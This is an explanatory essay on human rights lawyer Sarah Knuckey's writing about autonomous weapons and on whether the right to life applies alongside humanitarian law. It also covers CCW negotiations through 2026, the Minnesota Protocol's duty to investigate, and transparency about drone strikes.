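# Sarah Knuckey on human rights law and accountability for autonomous weapons

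## Sarah Knuckey's work on autonomous weapons

Sarah Knuckey is an international human rights lawyer who directs the Human Rights Clinic at Columbia Law School. From 2007 to 2016 she advised the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings. During that time she also followed and wrote about the first UN talks on autonomous weapons. UN experts and human rights organisations have argued that states must judge these weapons under human rights law as well as the law of armed conflict. Knuckey's work touches on this position, but she does not seem to have published a full statement of it. Her own writing on the weapons deals mostly with diplomacy and transparency, so the human rights reasoning has to come from UN reports she helped prepare and from other authors.

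### The weapons and the two bodies of law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns (2013), then Special Rapporteur, gave nearly the same definition in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, accepted it. An ordinary armed drone falls outside the definition because a pilot chooses the target and fires. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". With other weapons, a person is only "on the loop", watching and able to override. Heyns doubted that this power to override means much when the machine decides in nanoseconds, and counted such weapons as autonomous in effect.

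Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what fighters may attack, and how. They must distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Human rights law sets out what states owe individuals in peace and, on the prevailing view, in war. Its central rule on killing is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) treats the two as the principal legal regimes for armed conflict.

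A case from before the UN talks shows why the choice between humanitarian law and human rights law matters for accountability. Israel had mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers along its border with Gaza. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston (2010), recorded in his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that one of these systems killed one person and injured four in March 2010, and that press accounts left it unclear whether they were farmers or gunmen. Under humanitarian law, the main question is whether the soldier at the controls could lawfully fire on these people given the information available. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but an honest mistake is not necessarily a crime, and a bereaved family has few ways to force an answer. Human rights law, where it applies, adds a duty to investigate any potentially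 unlawful death and gives the family a right to a remedy.

In that incident there was at least a soldier to question. Alston also reported plans for a "closed loop" version of the system, in which no person would take part in identifying or killing the target. Lawyers call it an accountability gap when a machine causes an unlawful death and nobody can properly be held responsible. The gap would be a problem under either body of law, but human rights law also covers killings outside war, where humanitarian law does not apply. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) includes law enforcement among the expected uses of autonomous weapons.

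### Adviser to two Special Rapporteurs

Knuckey came to the subject through New York University School of Law, where she worked on, and later directed, a project on extrajudicial executions. The dates in Just Security's older profile, *Sarah Knuckey*, show that her advisory role spanned the terms of both Alston and Heyns. In 2010 Alston told the UN Human Rights Council that she and Hina Shamsi were his senior advisers. That August, in his last report to the General Assembly, he thanked them both for their research and expertise. The report contains a chapter on robotic weapons, and Knuckey later described it as the first time an independent UN expert had raised concerns about them at the UN.

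Alston began from the premise that such weapons matter for the right to life and that the human rights community should address them before they were in use. He applied both bodies of law and argued that as automation increases, it becomes harder to hold a state or a person responsible under either. Those who might be responsible include the programmer, the official who approved the program, the commander, and the soldier who could have intervened and did not. On the duty to investigate, he added that any unmanned weapon, however automated, must not make it harder for a state to investigate wrongful conduct, and should make it easier. He did not ask for a ban. He thought robots might use force more sparingly than frightened soldiers and might record what they did, and he recommended an expert group to work out how the technology could support compliance with both bodies of law.

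This chapter comes closer to a human rights argument about autonomous weapons than anything else Knuckey contributed to before 2013. But Alston signed the text, and he did not specify which parts drew on her research.

In the 2013 report, Heyns thanked Knuckey and two human rights centres at New York University for preparing background materials and hosting an expert consultation in October 2012. He thanked four other people for helping to write the report, and the European University Institute for a second consultation in February 2013. Knuckey's contribution was therefore preparatory and came about half a year before publication. That is weak grounds for crediting her with Heyns's conclusions, which include that states should adopt national moratoria and that the weapons raise concerns under both bodies of law. Columbia Law School's page *Sarah Knuckey* lists a 2013 article by Knuckey and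 Heyns on the long-term legal implications of targeted killings, but the two have no joint article on autonomous weapons.

She also advised the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that scientists and others founded in 2009 to press for an international debate on these weapons. ICRAC's page *Sarah Knuckey* gives her title as "Independent Legal Advisor", though she wrote in 2013 that she gave the group independent legal advice on an ad hoc basis. ICRAC campaigned for a ban, but Knuckey never endorses one in her posts from this period.

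### The posts of 2013 and 2014

Only five texts are unquestionably Knuckey's, all of them posts on Just Security, an online forum for national security law where she is a founding editor. They date from October 2013 to May 2014 and cover the issue from a scientists' petition to the first meeting of governments.

The petition came from ICRAC, which had collected the signatures of 272 scientists in 37 countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York*. They gave three reasons for a ban: autonomous targeting might undermine human responsibility, the weapons might be unable to comply with the legal limits on force, and rival systems might interact in unstable ways. In *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting*, her post of 16 October 2013, Knuckey used the occasion to map the whole debate. Its legal side, as she saw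 it, turned mainly on two questions:

- whether states that used the weapons would obey international law more closely or less, and above all whether fewer or more civilians would die;
- whether the weapons would strengthen or weaken legal accountability.

The strategic concerns were an arms race and a lower threshold for resorting to force. The arguments on the other side were deterrence, national security and perhaps easier humanitarian intervention. Knuckey reported the ethical argument that killing by machine destroys human dignity and removes the restraint that human emotions can provide. She also gave the replies that human judgment would remain but move to the design phase, and that a machine could be built without the emotions that lead soldiers to commit abuses.

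Knuckey took no side in any of this. Apart from the names of organisations, her only reference to human rights is to a "human rights literature" on the weapons, one of several literatures she mentions. Both of her legal questions could include human rights law, which is part of international law and has a good deal to do with accountability, but she did not make that connection.

A month later, on 15 November 2013, the 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of arms, agreed on a mandate for a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May. In *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Knuckey gave much of the credit to scientists, UN Special Rapporteurs and civil society groups, and singled out France among governments. She was wary of the CCW as a forum. It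 had produced a pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but slow progress and a failure to reach consensus had led to separate treaty processes for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. In those earlier disputes some had argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and she observed that the same argument was now being made about autonomous weapons. This is about as close as she comes in the posts to giving an opinion on the law, and she does not mention human rights law.

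Knuckey's *Start of first inter-governmental expert meeting on autonomous weapons* covers the first day of the meeting, which opened in Geneva on 13 May 2014. It records about 30 opening statements, all of which welcomed the talks. Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan called for a ban. The reasons she listed for that position included the concern that the weapons would create an "accountability vacuum", which she attributed to the states and did not develop. Canada thought existing humanitarian law seemed sufficient for now. The report mentions human rights once, in a parenthesis noting that some states said other forums, such as the Human Rights Council, could also take up the subject.

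That lunchtime she moderated a side event called "The Need for New International Law", which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) had organised. One of her speakers, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, put the human rights case to the delegates later that week. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, Docherty (2014) named the accountability gap and the human rights implications of the weapons as two areas of great concern. Knuckey's role as moderator is only weak evidence that she shared these concerns.

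The official programme had 18 invited expert speakers, none of them women. Knuckey responded on 14 May with a post, *Do women have anything to say about autonomous weapons?*, which listed women working in the field. The post does not discuss human rights law.

On 16 May she summarized the week in *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons* and identified four issues for the future.

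**Autonomous weapons were now on the international agenda.** Nearly all the states that made concluding comments wanted the CCW talks to continue.

Brazil and Switzerland, among others, had stressed that the debate needed to be ethical and political as well as technical and legal. In this context, Knuckey remarked that human rights, humanity and human dignity were "frequently referenced".

"Meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep real control over decisions to use force, was emerging as a possible guiding principle. Germany saw an "emerging consensus" that such control should cover targeting decisions. India wanted more discussion, the United States questioned whether the concept could serve as the key guideline, and Pakistan thought it was insufficient without a ban.

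**States needed to discuss how to review autonomous weapons before using them.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of every new weapon. Knuckey pointed to long-standing concerns that outsiders could not tell which governments carried out these reviews, or how. Several states had suggested sharing good practice or improving transparency.

The remark about human rights is the only one in the five posts that addresses their place in the debate, and she put it with ethics and politics rather than with law. When she discussed law, in the passage on reviews, she gave compliance with humanitarian law as the standard. Article 36 is wider than that, since it also covers any other rule of international law that binds the state, which could include human rights treaties.

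It is hard to infer Knuckey's own position from this, because she was reporting what governments said in a forum built around humanitarian law. A faithful report of such a meeting would contain little human rights law whatever she believed. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision, also took part, and its paper *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* credits her with noting that week how valuable the discussions of ethics and morality had been. The posts are good evidence of which questions she thought worth pursuing, transparency above all, but they don't show her either making or rejecting the human rights argument.

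### After 2014

Knuckey gave a presentation on autonomous weapons in 2015 and published a book chapter on transparency about them in 2016. Her latest known text on the subject is an October 2016 update to her post on women experts. The 2016 chapter is the only item on autonomous weapons in Columbia's list of her publications. That list leaves out some blog posts, including all five described here, so she may well have written a short later piece.

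Her research interests have changed. ICRAC's page on her, which dates from after she moved to Columbia in July 2014, lists "new weapons technologies" among her research topics. Her current Just Security profile lists human rights in war, human rights methods, teaching and mental health, and mentions a 2026 book on decolonial human rights practice. It also notes that she chaired the legal working group for the revised Minnesota Protocol, the UN guidelines on investigating potentially unlawful deaths.

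## The right to life alongside the law of armed conflict

The argument that states must judge autonomous weapons under human rights law has four steps:

1. Human rights law binds states in war as well as in peace.
2. It forbids them to take life arbitrarily.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the state that deployed it has killed that person.
4. A state may therefore use such a weapon only if the resulting deaths would not be arbitrary.

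The argument comes from a treaty, a court opinion and the work of UN experts rather than from Knuckey. Critics mostly dispute the scope of its first step and how much its conclusion adds to the rules armies must already follow.

### From the Covenant to the weapon

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to suspend some rights in a public emergency, but not the right to life. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the Covenant's protection does not cease in war and that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life applies in hostilities too. It rejected some states' suggestion that the Covenant was meant for peacetime and that only the law of armed conflict governed killing in battle. But it added that the law of armed conflict, as the *lex specialis* (the more specialised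 law), determines what counts as arbitrary in hostilities.

The Covenant does not define "arbitrarily". The fullest interpretation is in *General comment No. 36* (2019), adopted in 2018 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant. General comments do not bind states, though courts often give them weight. According to the Committee, a killing that breaches international or domestic law is generally arbitrary, and one that domestic law permits can still be arbitrary. The concept also covers injustice, "lack of predictability", and failures of due process, necessity and proportionality. The Committee first used the phrase about predictability in a case about detention, where the issue was how officials had behaved, so the phrase was not written for autonomous weapons.

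The third step rests on the general law of state responsibility, under which the acts of a state's armed forces and police are acts of the state. A weapon has no legal standing of its own, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it. An official need not have chosen the victim, because the Committee defines deprivation of life as harm that is intentional "or otherwise foreseeable and preventable". The Committee also holds a state responsible when a private firm that the state has authorised to use lethal force breaches Article 6. Since a state can't escape responsibility by delegating to a company, it would be strange if it could do so by delegating to a machine. Whether any individual can be held responsible is a separate and harder question.

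In a passage on weapons near the end of the comment, the Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. It said that states should not develop or operate them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant international law. This condition stops short of a ban. It puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but the Committee did not explain what would count as proof.

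### One killing under two tests

Whether a killing is arbitrary depends heavily on whether the state is policing or fighting an armed conflict. This distinction would matter if, for example, an armed autonomous drone killed a farmer because its software had classified his hoe as a rifle.

In the first version, the drone guards a border post in peacetime. The rules for policing apply, even if soldiers run the post. According to the Committee, officials may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The farmer threatened nobody, so the killing was arbitrary.

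The killing would probably have been arbitrary even if the man had been carrying a rifle instead of a hoe. A man walking near a fence with a gun is not yet an imminent threat to anyone's life, and guards would normally have to warn him, wait or try to arrest him. The Committee gives the example of an escaping prisoner, whom guards may not shoot unless he poses a serious and imminent threat to others. A drone that recognised rifles perfectly would still have to determine what the man intended to do, and whether something short of killing him would be enough.

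The state might plead an honest mistake. The European Court of Human Rights considered this plea in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers in Gibraltar shot three IRA members they mistakenly believed were about to set off a bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest but still found a violation of the right to life, because the authorities had not planned and controlled the operation with enough care. A drone has no beliefs, so in the farmer's case a court would probably go straight to the planning. It would ask who decided that the drone could fire at people carrying rifle-shaped objects, what tests they had run, and why no guard had to confirm the target.

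In the second version, the same drone flies over farmland in a combat zone. On the usual reading of humanitarian law, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is walking away and poses no immediate threat, without first trying to capture him. If the man had been an enemy fighter with a rifle, killing him would have been lawful, and generally not arbitrary under Article 6. But he was a civilian, and the rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

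Even so, the farmer's death doesn't prove a breach. A lot depends on what the people who planned the attack knew and could have done. If tests had shown that the software confused farm tools with rifles, and commanders sent the drone over fields at harvest time anyway, they failed to take precautions. If the tests had gone well and commanders had good reason to think that all civilians had left the area, the death may be an error that breaches neither body of law. Proportionality would matter if the drone had instead attacked a gun position and its users had expected the blast to kill a farmer nearby. They would have had to weigh his death against the military advantage.

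In the Committee's view, attacks that break these rules and endanger civilians also violate Article 6. Human rights law therefore changes little about whom a state may kill in combat. It adds more to the state's duties afterwards, including the duty to investigate and provide a remedy. It also matters a great deal where combat and policing overlap. Soldiers at a checkpoint or in an occupied town are often policing during a war, and a drone set to attack anyone it identifies as an enemy fighter could kill unlawfully there even if it identified every target correctly.

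### Heyns on whether machines can comply and whether they should kill

Heyns's 2013 report, for which Knuckey helped prepare background materials, starts from the premise that arbitrary deprivation of life is unlawful in both peacetime and armed conflict. Heyns asks whether machines could meet the legal standards and, separately, whether they should make decisions to kill even if they could.

Heyns gave a mixed answer on whether robots could comply with the law of armed conflict. He doubted that they could tell whether a soldier was wounded or about to surrender, or distinguish civilians from insurgents who differ from them only in behaviour. Proportionality was also a problem because lawyers explain it with notions such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander", and nobody knew whether programmers could translate these into code. But human soldiers do not set a very high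 standard. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only after being fired upon. Heyns also reported the argument that if robots complied better than soldiers, states might have a duty to use them.

He concluded that the weapons might comply in some settings, for example on a traditional battlefield if they only returned fire. They might not comply in others, for example where a robot has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes, a situation much like the farmer's case.

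Heyns was more pessimistic about policing. He thought robots were bound to struggle with the stricter human rights standard, and he feared governments would use them to suppress demonstrations. He also worried about killings of suspected terrorists in countries with no armed conflict. Human rights law governs such killings, but a state that treats the whole world as a battlefield will apply the looser test from the law of armed conflict.

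Heyns's other question would remain even if autonomous weapons saved lives on average, and it concerns enemy fighters as much as civilians. He set out an argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. On this view, a killing that a machine decides on is inherently arbitrary. If Asaro is right, the drone would violate Article 6 even if its target really was an enemy carrying a rifle, so the comparison of the two tests would hardly matter.

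This is the most ambitious form of the right-to-life argument, and its legal basis is weak. The supporting texts in the report are a 1907 treaty rule that combatants must have a person in command and the Martens Clause, a general provision that invokes the principle of humanity. Neither contains the requirement that Asaro finds. An officer who sends out an autonomous drone is also a person in command. Heyns presented the claim as Asaro's and supported it mainly with moral reasons. He thought someone should have to make the decision and live with each death. He added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do.

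Given these doubts, Heyns proposed a moratorium. He wanted the Human Rights Council to call on all states to suspend at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until an international framework was in place. An expert panel would report within a year. In the meantime, anyone who wanted to deploy such a weapon would have to show that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances. He praised a 2012 US Department of Defense directive as a partial model because it barred the development and fielding of these weapons unless certain procedures were followed. General Comment 36 later took a similar approach, under which a weapon should not be deployed until its lawfulness has been established.

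### The case for relying on humanitarian law

Several governments and scholars think humanitarian law is enough. States wrote it for battle, where soldiers can't treat every enemy as a suspect to arrest, and commanders need one set of rules they can teach and apply. On this view, adding human rights law risks confusion or brings police standards into war.

The 1996 opinion answers the worry about police standards fairly well. The Court did not apply them to battle, and neither did the Human Rights Committee. Both treated humanitarian law as the main guide to what is arbitrary in hostilities. But the Court used humanitarian law to interpret the right to life, and did not say that the right disappears. The humanitarian-law view also does not help with the case of the farmer at the border post, because humanitarian law does not apply there.

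A more serious objection concerns killings abroad. Article 2 of the Covenant obliges a state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Since 1995 the United States has argued that both conditions must be met, and that the Covenant therefore does not apply to its forces overseas. It repeated this in 2017 in its comments on the draft of General Comment 36. If that is correct, an American drone strike in another country can't violate the Covenant, whether a person or a machine selects the target, and whether the Covenant covers a killing at a border could depend on which side the victim was on.

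In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in a 2010 internal memorandum that the treaty did not compel the American position that it does not apply outside US territory. The Human Rights Committee went further than the Court in General Comment 36, which extended protection to people abroad when a state's military activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". This would cover most drone strikes.

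Not every court would go that far. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had not exercised jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia, so the European human rights convention did not apply to attacks in that phase. In July 2025 the same court took a much broader view and held Russia responsible under the convention for military attacks in Ukraine. The trend is towards applying the convention abroad, but a strike on territory that the attacking state doesn't control is still the hardest case for the human rights argument. The treaty objection also does not affect customary law, and Heyns based the right to life on both custom and treaties.

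Defenders of the humanitarian-law view add that legal reviews can keep unlawful weapons out of use. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that states should adapt the existing law of war gradually, through such reviews and national policies. They thought a ban would not work and might rule out weapons that would spare civilians. At the CCW meeting of April 2015, the US delegation also stressed reviews and suggested that states work on best practices for them.

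Heyns wanted reviews too, but pointed to their limits. A state reviews its own weapons, so the process depends on its good faith, and it does not have to disclose the result. A review also takes place before anyone uses the weapon and considers how it will normally work, but whether a death is arbitrary depends on the circumstances of that death. Article 36 is not limited to humanitarian law, so a review of a border drone would have to include the policing test and would be inadequate if it stopped at humanitarian law.

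Heyns had warned that governments would go to war more readily if machines took the risks. He also answered an objection he found in an earlier article by Anderson and Waxman, that the same logic would make smart bombs and high-altitude bombing just as suspect, since they also reduce casualties. He replied that reducing the danger to one's own forces is different from removing it, and that once it is removed, it is doubtful whether "war" is still the right word. He added that even if each conflict killed fewer people, more frequent conflicts could kill more in total. This second point is a prediction about how governments will behave, and he had no data to test it.

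### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Since 2024 a CCW group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been working on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text that delegations revised from session to session. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes autonomous weapons in nearly the same terms as Heyns had.

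Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that in September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

The place of human rights law came up in a dispute over wording at the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. The chair's draft allowed states to use the weapons only in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). In Human Rights Watch's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed this wording because it left room for human rights law. She also wanted explicit references to human rights law but was willing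 to leave them for later negotiations.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows how governments divided. Bangladesh defended the draft, arguing that the legality of the weapons does not depend on humanitarian law alone, and listed "applicable human rights obligations" among the other relevant rules. Panama also mentioned human rights law. Israel objected that the paragraph was about armed conflict and that the wording risked "importing obligations from other legal regimes". The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". Canada supported this wording, and the United Kingdom supported it as an alternative. Norway thought the American wording meant much the same as the draft, since it would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict.

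On 3 September the chair circulated a revision. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he had brought the disputed paragraph into line with the convention's preamble and adjusted the next paragraph, on control and human judgment, to match. The group adopted its report by consensus late the following night.

Accounts of the result differ. Human Rights Watch wrote that Russia and the United States had weakened the text, and that its scope had shrunk from all international law to humanitarian law only. But when In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he said it required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That wording is close to the American proposal and, on Norway's reading, broader than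 humanitarian law.

The compromise leaves the old disagreement unresolved, because governments that accept the 1996 opinion can still read the phrase as including human rights law, while those that think humanitarian law displaces it in war can read the phrase as excluding it. Türkiye had already said, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, that the references to control and human judgment set no new standard beyond existing humanitarian law. On either reading, the phrase and the convention itself apply only to armed conflict, so neither covers a drone at a peacetime border post.

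The review conference took up the report in November. On 21 November governments pledged further discussions to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, and the outcome disappointed human rights groups. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions.

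## The duty to investigate and the need for information

Judging whether the farmer's death was arbitrary requires knowing what the drone detected, what its users knew about its faults, and whether they could have prevented the mistake. The state holds nearly all of this information, so human rights law obliges it to investigate. The right to life would offer little protection if a government could kill someone without having to find out why it happened.

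*The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), published by OHCHR, the UN human rights office, is the standard guide to such investigations. It replaces a 1991 UN manual that lawyers in Minnesota had organised. Heyns began the revision in 2014. According to ICLA's *Minnesota Protocol*, a page by a law institute at the University of Pretoria, the organisers invited experts in early 2015 and chose Knuckey to chair the legal working group. She is therefore much more closely connected to the duty to investigate than to Heyns's conclusions on autonomous weapons. But the two working groups had 22 experts, so it would be wrong to credit her with any particular rule.

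The Protocol is expert guidance and, unlike a treaty, does not bind states. But international courts have relied on the 1991 version, and the Human Rights Committee cites the revised one in General Comment 36.

### What the Minnesota Protocol requires

Under the Protocol, the duty begins when a state knows, or should know, of a potentially unlawful death. A reasonable allegation is enough, and the family does not have to file a formal complaint. When the state itself has caused a death outside hostilities, it must investigate even if nobody has suggested that the killing was unlawful. The farmer's death at the peacetime border post would trigger the duty at once.

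The investigation must be prompt, effective and thorough, independent and impartial, and transparent. Promptness means starting as soon as possible and avoiding unreasonable delay. With a drone, a delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal, because engineers may update its software or new recordings may overwrite old ones.

An effective investigation must be able to identify those responsible and help prevent further deaths. Investigators must examine not only the person who directly caused the death but also officials in the chain of command, and the policies and systemic failures that contributed to it. This broad scope suits autonomous weapons well, though the drafters were probably thinking of police forces and death squads. In the farmer's case nobody pulled a trigger, and the failures that matter probably happened months earlier, during testing or procurement.

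An independent investigation would be difficult to arrange. Investigators must have no ties to the suspects or to their units and agencies. That excludes the border force, and arguably also the defence ministry office that tested and approved the drone. The only people able to read the drone's records might be the manufacturer's engineers, whose employer has an interest in the result.

Transparency requires the state to open both the process and the findings of an investigation to the public and the victim's family. The state may withhold some information, for example to protect witnesses or sensitive military operations, but not to hide what happened to the victim or to help those responsible escape accountability.

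### Deaths in hostilities

No army could hold a full inquest into every death on a battlefield, and the Protocol does not ask for one. When an attack appears to have caused casualties, the state should carry out an assessment afterwards to establish the facts, including whether the targeting was accurate. What happens next depends on what it finds:

- If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must investigate fully and prosecute those responsible.
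- If someone suspects or alleges a lesser breach of humanitarian law, the state must at least inquire further.
- If evidence of unlawful conduct emerges at any stage, a full investigation should follow.

The Protocol also allows for practical obstacles, especially when the death occurred on territory the state does not control. A state that cannot follow the guidance should record the reasons and explain them publicly.

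The duty under humanitarian law to investigate suspected war crimes is narrower. Commanders must also report and suppress breaches, and special rules govern inquiries into the deaths of prisoners of war. These obligations do not create a general duty to find out why a civilian died or to tell the family.

In the case of the farmer in the combat zone, the difference could determine whether anyone examines the software. A war crimes inquiry could close once investigators were satisfied that nobody had meant to attack a civilian. Those conducting an assessment under the Protocol would still have to ask why the targeting was wrong. In practice the gap may be smaller, since well-run armies review their strikes anyway to fight better, but they can keep the results to themselves.

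The duty to investigate can apply even where other human rights obligations do not. The European Court of Human Rights found that the European convention did not cover attacks during the 2008 fighting in Georgia, but that Russia still had a duty to investigate the deaths, partly because of alleged war crimes and because Russia controlled the territory soon afterwards. A family could therefore have a right to an investigation of a strike even if the court would not rule on the strike itself.

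Autonomous weapons create a particular problem for deciding when the duty to investigate applies. If a drone mistakes a farmer for an armed man and kills him, its record will list him as an armed man. If officials use that record to decide which deaths look suspicious, his will not be among them. The duty to investigate then depends on outsiders, such as relatives, journalists or aid workers, who can show that the record is wrong.

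### Knuckey's case for transparency

In *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency*, Knuckey (2016) approached the same problem from the side of arms control. She began by noting that the legal debate over whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law rested largely on forecasts of how good the technology would become, where armies would use it, and how well states would control it. A conclusive judgment would need detailed information about a system as built or used, and hardly anyone had discussed how the world would get that information.

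Her chapter offers a framework that divides transparency by the kind of information, the relationship between those who give and receive it, and the reason for sharing it. She did not propose that states publish everything. An argument about whether a weapon should be "transparent" would miss these distinctions. In the farmer's case, for example, the state might refuse to publish the drone's target profile (the description of what it may attack) because enemies could use it to avoid detection. It would have much less reason to keep the profile from a judge with security clearance. The family may not need the profile, but they do need to know why the drone fired.

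In the published summary, Knuckey justifies sharing information on the grounds of lawful development and use, democratic legitimacy, and states' own strategic and security interests. The only branch of law she names is humanitarian law, when she refers to its rules on the conduct of hostilities. She also asks how anyone will know whether states are using the weapons "in compliance with international law", which could include human rights law. Her reasoning readily applies to human rights law, since judging the border killing would require even more facts than judging a battlefield attack. But the summary does not show that she based the need for information on the right to life.

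Knuckey had already raised the subject with governments on 17 April 2015, when she spoke on a panel about transparency on the last day of the second CCW meeting of experts. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2015) records that Knuckey described how transparency would help countries hold evidence-based discussions. She added that transparency alone would not answer the many legal and ethical questions about the weapons.

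Campaigners for a ban agreed with that caveat. Human Rights Watch (2015) told the meeting that states should disclose more about existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy, including how people kept control over them, but that disclosure would not be enough. Ray Acheson, in *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons*, accepted transparency as one element of prevention but did not want it to become the main focus of the talks.

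Germany and Sweden were interested in taking the idea further, but according to Wareham, China, India, Belarus and Russia called the subject premature. Cuba wanted a common understanding of the weapons first, and Russia complained that without a full definition the discussion would cover only hypothetical situations. India also feared that talking solely about transparency would legitimise the production of the weapons. Russia also doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, because of commercial interests and the advantage it might give them.

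Wareham's notes record no reply from Knuckey, but her chapter, published the following year, in effect gives one. She argues that discussions of transparency "should not wait" until the wider debate matures or states agree on what to do about the weapons. If those discussions did wait, states would develop autonomy without any shared expectations about disclosure.

Later events support her on timing. About a decade after the meeting, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the CCW expert group had still not adopted a formal definition of autonomous weapons. States that insisted on a definition first would have had to put off transparency for all that time. The chapter also offers an answer to India, because Knuckey asks how states would ensure compliance with a ban on autonomous targeting. Even under a ban, nobody could tell without information whether a remotely piloted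 drone had acquired software that lets it attack by itself. The diplomatic worry remains that governments might discuss transparency instead of negotiating rules. Russia's doubt about whether states would disclose anything is harder to answer, and the history of drone strikes supports it.

### The record of drone strikes

American drones have human operators, so somebody could always explain a strike, but families still learned very little. *Out of the Shadows* (2017), a report by Knuckey's clinic and the Sana'a Center for Strategic Studies, a Yemeni research institute, examined 15 years of strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Moorehead, Hussein and Alhariri were its lead authors, and Knuckey initiated the project, helped supervise it and contributed research. The report found that the US government had specifically acknowledged only about 153 of the 721 strikes that the Bureau of Investigative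 Journalism had recorded since 2002, most of them since 2014.

The secrecy made it impossible to settle even how many civilians had died. For 2009 to 2016, independent organisations put the minimum at almost 400 civilian casualties in the three countries, while the government put the number below 120. Either side could have been wrong, but the government had not broken its figures down by country or year, so outsiders could not match them against particular strikes to find where the counts differed.

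Moorehead and colleagues also describe what this meant for relatives. Yaslem Saeed bin Ishaq, whose son died in a strike in Yemen in 2013, told them, "We want to know why our son got killed, and we demand justice." Rafiq ur Rehman, a teacher whose mother died in a strike in Pakistan, did not know how to assure children that the drone would not come back, because he did not understand why it had killed her. Such families had no clear procedure for bringing an allegation. In American courts, the government invoked state secrets to keep out evidence, which could end a case before a judge considered what had happened.

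Even when the military investigated, it had few people for the work. *Game Changer* (2017), a report by the legal charity Reprieve, noted that US Central Command, which covers Yemen, had two full-time investigators of civilian casualties. Survivors of two ground raids in Yemen told Reprieve that no American official had tried to contact them. Little had improved by 2021, when *Civilian Harm from the United States’ Use of Lethal Force in Yemen*, by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights, examined 12 American operations, ten of them air strikes. The United States had acknowledged civilian harm in one of the 12.

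These groups campaign on the issue and rely heavily on witnesses in hard-to-reach places, so their casualty figures are uncertain. The number of acknowledged strikes is more certain because it depends on the government's public statements.

The clinic's report connects information with human rights more directly than the summary of Knuckey's chapter does. It treats disclosure as part of a victim's right to a remedy and recommends what the government should release after each investigation. The list in the Sana'a Center for Strategic Studies' edition includes the steps investigators took, whether they interviewed witnesses and relatives, what precautions the attackers had taken, and why civilians died. All of it could apply to an autonomous weapon almost unchanged. The report is about piloted drones, however, and it too cautions that transparency would not solve every problem with the strikes.

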